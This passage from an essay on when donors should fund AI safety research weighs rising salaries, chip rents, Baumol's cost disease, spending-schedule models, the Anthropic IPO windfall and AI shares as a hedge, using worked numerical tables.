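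People can't respond to higher pay if they don't know about it. Romer had an assistant ask 60 leading science and engineering departments for admissions information for their graduate programmes, and none said what their graduates earned, even after a follow-up request. Seven of ten business schools included graduates' earnings in their application packs. Safety groups that advertise their pay, as METR does, may therefore attract some people who wouldn't be drawn by a higher but unpublished salary.

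### Baumol's cost disease

Costs can rise even if donors' spending has no effect on pay. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to play a piece as it did a century earlier, yet musicians earn far more. Other industries had become more productive and raised wages, so orchestras had to pay more to keep musicians from leaving. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

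AI companies can pay engineers more as their products earn more. A safety nonprofit that recruits from the same pool has to raise its pay too, even if its own researchers don't get more done. If pay rises 5% a year and a theorist writes the same number of papers, each paper costs 63% more after ten years.

Baumol's argument also applies within a single study. *What Remains Scarce After AGI* (2026), a discussion with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, describes how machines made goods cheap and people then spent more on services. Something similar happens to a research budget when agents do the coding but people still choose the questions and judge the results.

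| | Coding | Human judgement | Total cost of a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| After one year | $5,000 | $60,000 | $65,000 |
| After two years | $500 | $72,000 | $72,500 |

Coding gets 90% cheaper each year and judgement gets 20% more expensive. The study's cost falls by 35% in the first year, then starts to rise because almost nothing is left to save on coding. A donor who sees one year of fast productivity growth therefore shouldn't assume it will continue.

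### The test for waiting one year

A donor who invests money for a year gains the investment return and any growth in research productivity, but pays next year's costs. The amount of research the money buys next year, compared with this year, is:

(1 + investment return) × (1 + productivity growth) ÷ cost ratio

Above 1, waiting buys more research, and below 1 it buys less. The cost ratios in the table come from the earlier worked examples.

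| Case | Investment return | Productivity growth | Cost ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay and chip rents | 7% | 10% | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| The same, with much more help from AI | 7% | 40% | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| Each study also needs twice the computing | 7% | 10% | 1.46 | 0.81 |
| A computing-heavy group whose token prices halve | 7% | 10% | 0.93 | 1.27 |

In the first case, the donor has little reason to prefer giving now or waiting. With a 7% return, productivity has to grow 11% to offset a cost ratio of 1.19, and 36% to offset 1.46. Both are possible on the current evidence about AI agents, depending on how easy their work is to check. Three years at an annual factor of 1.26 would double what the money buys, and three years at 0.81 would nearly halve it.

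The cost ratio of 1.46 already includes the extra computing, so the productivity figure in that row must exclude it. If the extra computing makes each study more valuable, the result of 0.81 understates the case for waiting.

The test measures how much research the money buys, but not the value of having that research a year earlier. If a study that arrives a year late is worth a fraction v of what it would be worth now, waiting is better only when the test's result multiplied by v is more than 1. For a result of 1.26, v must be above 0.79, so losing a fifth of the value to the delay roughly cancels the gain.

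A test of a model that goes on sale next month may be nearly useless if it is delayed by a year. A new interpretability method would lose less of its value from the same delay, but other researchers would lose a year in which they could have built on it. A study of failures that will appear only in future models may lose nothing, and could improve if the researchers wait for a model that has them.

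A donor can also give now for research that happens later. In 2024, for example, FAR AI spent only about a third of what it took in. A nonprofit with reserves can invest them while it waits for cheaper agents. It can also offer researchers jobs that last several years, which it couldn't safely do if the donor kept the money.

### Michael Dickens's spending model

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, models how quickly donors should spend. The model treats all donors to AI safety as one donor with a fixed amount of money. It assumes that a developer will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, at some unknown date. Everybody dies unless donors have paid for enough safety research by then. If they have, they can spend the rest of their money on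 other good things.

The donor decides once every ten years how much to spend and invests the rest. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed are unknown, so the model draws both from log-normal distributions, which allow for values far above the median. It values leftover money logarithmically, so each additional dollar adds less value. The model finds the spending schedule with the best expected result over two centuries.

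| Median date of AGI | Best spending schedule |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | A peak of about 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Dickens calls it a toy model and says its assumptions could easily be wrong. For research costs, the most important assumption is that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, which rules out the effect Goolsbee described. The model also measures the required research in dollars, so a dollar pays for the same amount of safety in every decade.

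A version with changing costs would need two rates of return. Money left over after AGI would still earn 7% a year, but money meant for research would change in value at the rate given by the waiting test. It would lose about 1% a year in the first case in the table above and gain 26% in the second. A loss should favour spending sooner, and a gain spending later. This might affect the timing of spending more than moving the expected date of AGI by a few years would.

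In reply to a reader, Dickens also tried applying the model to people's time instead of money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that AGI would arrive around 2050 and that work on recruiting and training increased the labour supply by 20% a year. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit and train until 2050. He wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly, and the calculation leaves out the need for experienced researchers to do the training. Still, the result shows how strongly a high return on training would favour investing in people first.

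In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) recommend faster spending. Their model suggests that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. Funders were actually spending at most 3%. In most cases, the model's best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the investment income.

### Giving before new donors arrive

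Jeff Kaufman, a donor who has also had to expand a research project, argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that giving soon would do more good than giving later. Many of Anthropic's employees shared his priorities and might soon have billions of dollars to give away, but the groups he wanted to support could not grow that fast.

In Kaufman's example, other donors give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. He can split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. The $100,000 he could give in either year would increase the charity's funding by 9% this year but only 1% next year.

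His argument would hold even if prices stayed the same, as long as each extra dollar paid for a less valuable project. But the new money could raise prices too. *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could give away about $50 billion a year to all causes. If 1% of that went to AI safety research, it would pay for about 1,500 more people at the $324,000 Forethought budgets for each additional FTE. The field couldn't train that many people in a year, so some of the money would probably raise the salaries of researchers already in it. A donor who gives before salaries rise gets more of those researchers' time for the same money.

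Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, seven months earlier than the forecast Kaufman had used. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion, five times the valuation he had mentioned. Its seven founders sold shares worth about $280 million each, according to UNN. They have pledged to give away 80% of their personal holdings, though the pledges are voluntary and revocable. Giving away 80% of their November proceeds alone would amount to about $1.6 billion.

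The money will arrive in stages. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they must schedule sales in advance, and many must wait at least 60 days. Any increase in research costs may therefore be spread over several years.

Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic's employees might want to fund different things. His case is also weaker for METR, which doesn't accept their donations. METR may still face higher costs if other groups use the new money to raise pay, so it could need its existing donors more after the windfall than before.

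*How Not to Fundraise from Anthropic Staff* predicts that spending so much money well will be a major challenge, and advises charities to prepare a credible plan for growth. This favours early gifts that prepare a group to use more money. Giving early matters less when a gift only pays for one more round of tests, unless the price of those tests is about to rise.

### Saving for cheap AI labour

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought make the opposite case for large donors in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about unfinished research. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and progress becomes very fast. They think a donor who expects this could earn 10 to 100 times their money by investing, then spend most of it when AI can replace human researchers.

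Research costs are central to the case made in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). A nonprofit that wants to grow today has to find, hire and train people. The paper argues that once an AI system can do a job, a donor can pay for as many equally skilled copies as they like without searching for candidates. The supply of researchers would then become extremely elastic, so a large donation would buy work without raising its price.

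MacAskill estimated that a large donor might spend 5% of their giving budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%, mainly because other donors' investments would grow too. In her example, a donor with $1 billion provides half of this year's funding. If everyone's money grows tenfold and other donors then give $1 trillion a year, the same donor has $10 billion but provides only about 1% of the total.

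The two sides make different assumptions about supply. Carol N's example measures a donor's influence by their share of all funding, which is accurate if the amount of useful research is fixed. Ten times as much money would then raise the price of research tenfold, and the donor would gain nothing by waiting. If AI can supply as much research as donors want at a stable price, a donor with ten times as much money can buy ten times as much research, regardless of other people's wealth.

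Neither extreme is likely, because AI labour needs chips, and AI companies would want as much computing power as they could get during an intelligence explosion. Donors might pay very little for AI researchers as capable as last year's, while the newest ones remained expensive. The cheaper ones would be enough for well-defined experiments, but human judgement could still limit the rest of the work, as in the Baumol example.

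Views differ less on spending now to prepare for later. MacAskill said that the best gifts now are often those that let donors give more, and more effectively, when it matters most. Carol N replied that most ordinary gifts do this anyway, because organisations need time to learn what works and earn trust. Her reply suggests giving $100 million to a programme of Manifund, which published the reply and distributes donations.

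MacAskill also worries that learning to give money away well takes years of experience that AI can't speed up. If so, a foundation that waited for cheap AI labour might waste much of what it bought. He and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who don't face the same difficulty in finding enough good projects to fund.

### Whether large funders have already solved the problem

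Some people argue that donors needn't worry about when to give, because large funders already adjust for timing. If Coefficient Giving expected an extra dollar to do more good in 2027 than in 2029, it would move money to 2027 until the difference disappeared. A small donor's timing would also matter little, since the funder could respond to an early gift of $100,000 by giving $100,000 less that year and more later.

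This requires the funder to forecast research costs well. Even SemiAnalysis didn't foresee the rise in chip rental prices, so a foundation would probably have missed it too. A funder may also lack the staff to assess more grants in a good year. And it can't move money that belongs to other donors, such as Anthropic's employees.

A funder could also get the timing of its spending right on average and still mistime particular kinds of work. By the figures in the waiting test, a dollar held for a year loses a fifth of its value if it goes to long agent studies, but gains a quarter if it goes to work that uses cheap tokens. The funder would need to pay for the agent studies sooner and the work with cheap tokens later, which requires better cost data than nonprofits now publish.

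### AI-company shares as a hedge

Shares in AI companies could be a hedge against rising research costs. A boom in AI would tend to raise share prices, engineers' pay and chip rents together, so a donor who held the shares would have more money when research was expensive.

The table compares three ways to invest $1 million for a year, using invented returns. In the boom, AI shares rise 50% and the cost ratio is 1.46. In the slump, they fall 40% and research costs don't change. In both cases, the ordinary fund returns 7% and productivity stays the same.

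| Investment | Research it buys after a boom, at today's costs | Research it buys after a slump, at today's costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $1.03 million | $600,000 |
| Ordinary fund | $730,000 | $1.07 million |
| Half of each | $880,000 | $840,000 |

The donor with only AI shares is protected in the boom but loses 40% in the slump. The mixture gives nearly the same result in both, so a donor who mainly wants a predictable amount of research should hold some AI shares but not too many.

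Shares may rise or fall much more than research costs. Anthropic's valuation grew about fivefold in the year after Kaufman wrote, although part of that was new money from investors. An early shareholder gained far more than they needed to cover the 2026 increases in METR's pay and H100 rents, but could lose just as much even if salaries don't fall.

Forethought points out that holding shares in today's leading AI companies is riskier if AGI takes longer to arrive, because valuations could crash or other companies could overtake them. Many safety donors already depend on the value of AI companies, so a crash would reduce their giving at the same time. A donor with money invested elsewhere could then keep nonprofits running, and researchers and chips might be cheaper.

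Anthropic's employees have less choice, since the rules on selling will keep much of their wealth in one company for some time. An employee who wants to protect a nonprofit from a crash can give it shares or cash early and let it diversify. Nonprofits can also reduce the risk themselves by renting chips on a one-year contract. This fixes the price of computing without a bet on any company's shares, but the nonprofit overpays if rents fall, as they did for Blackwell chips in November.
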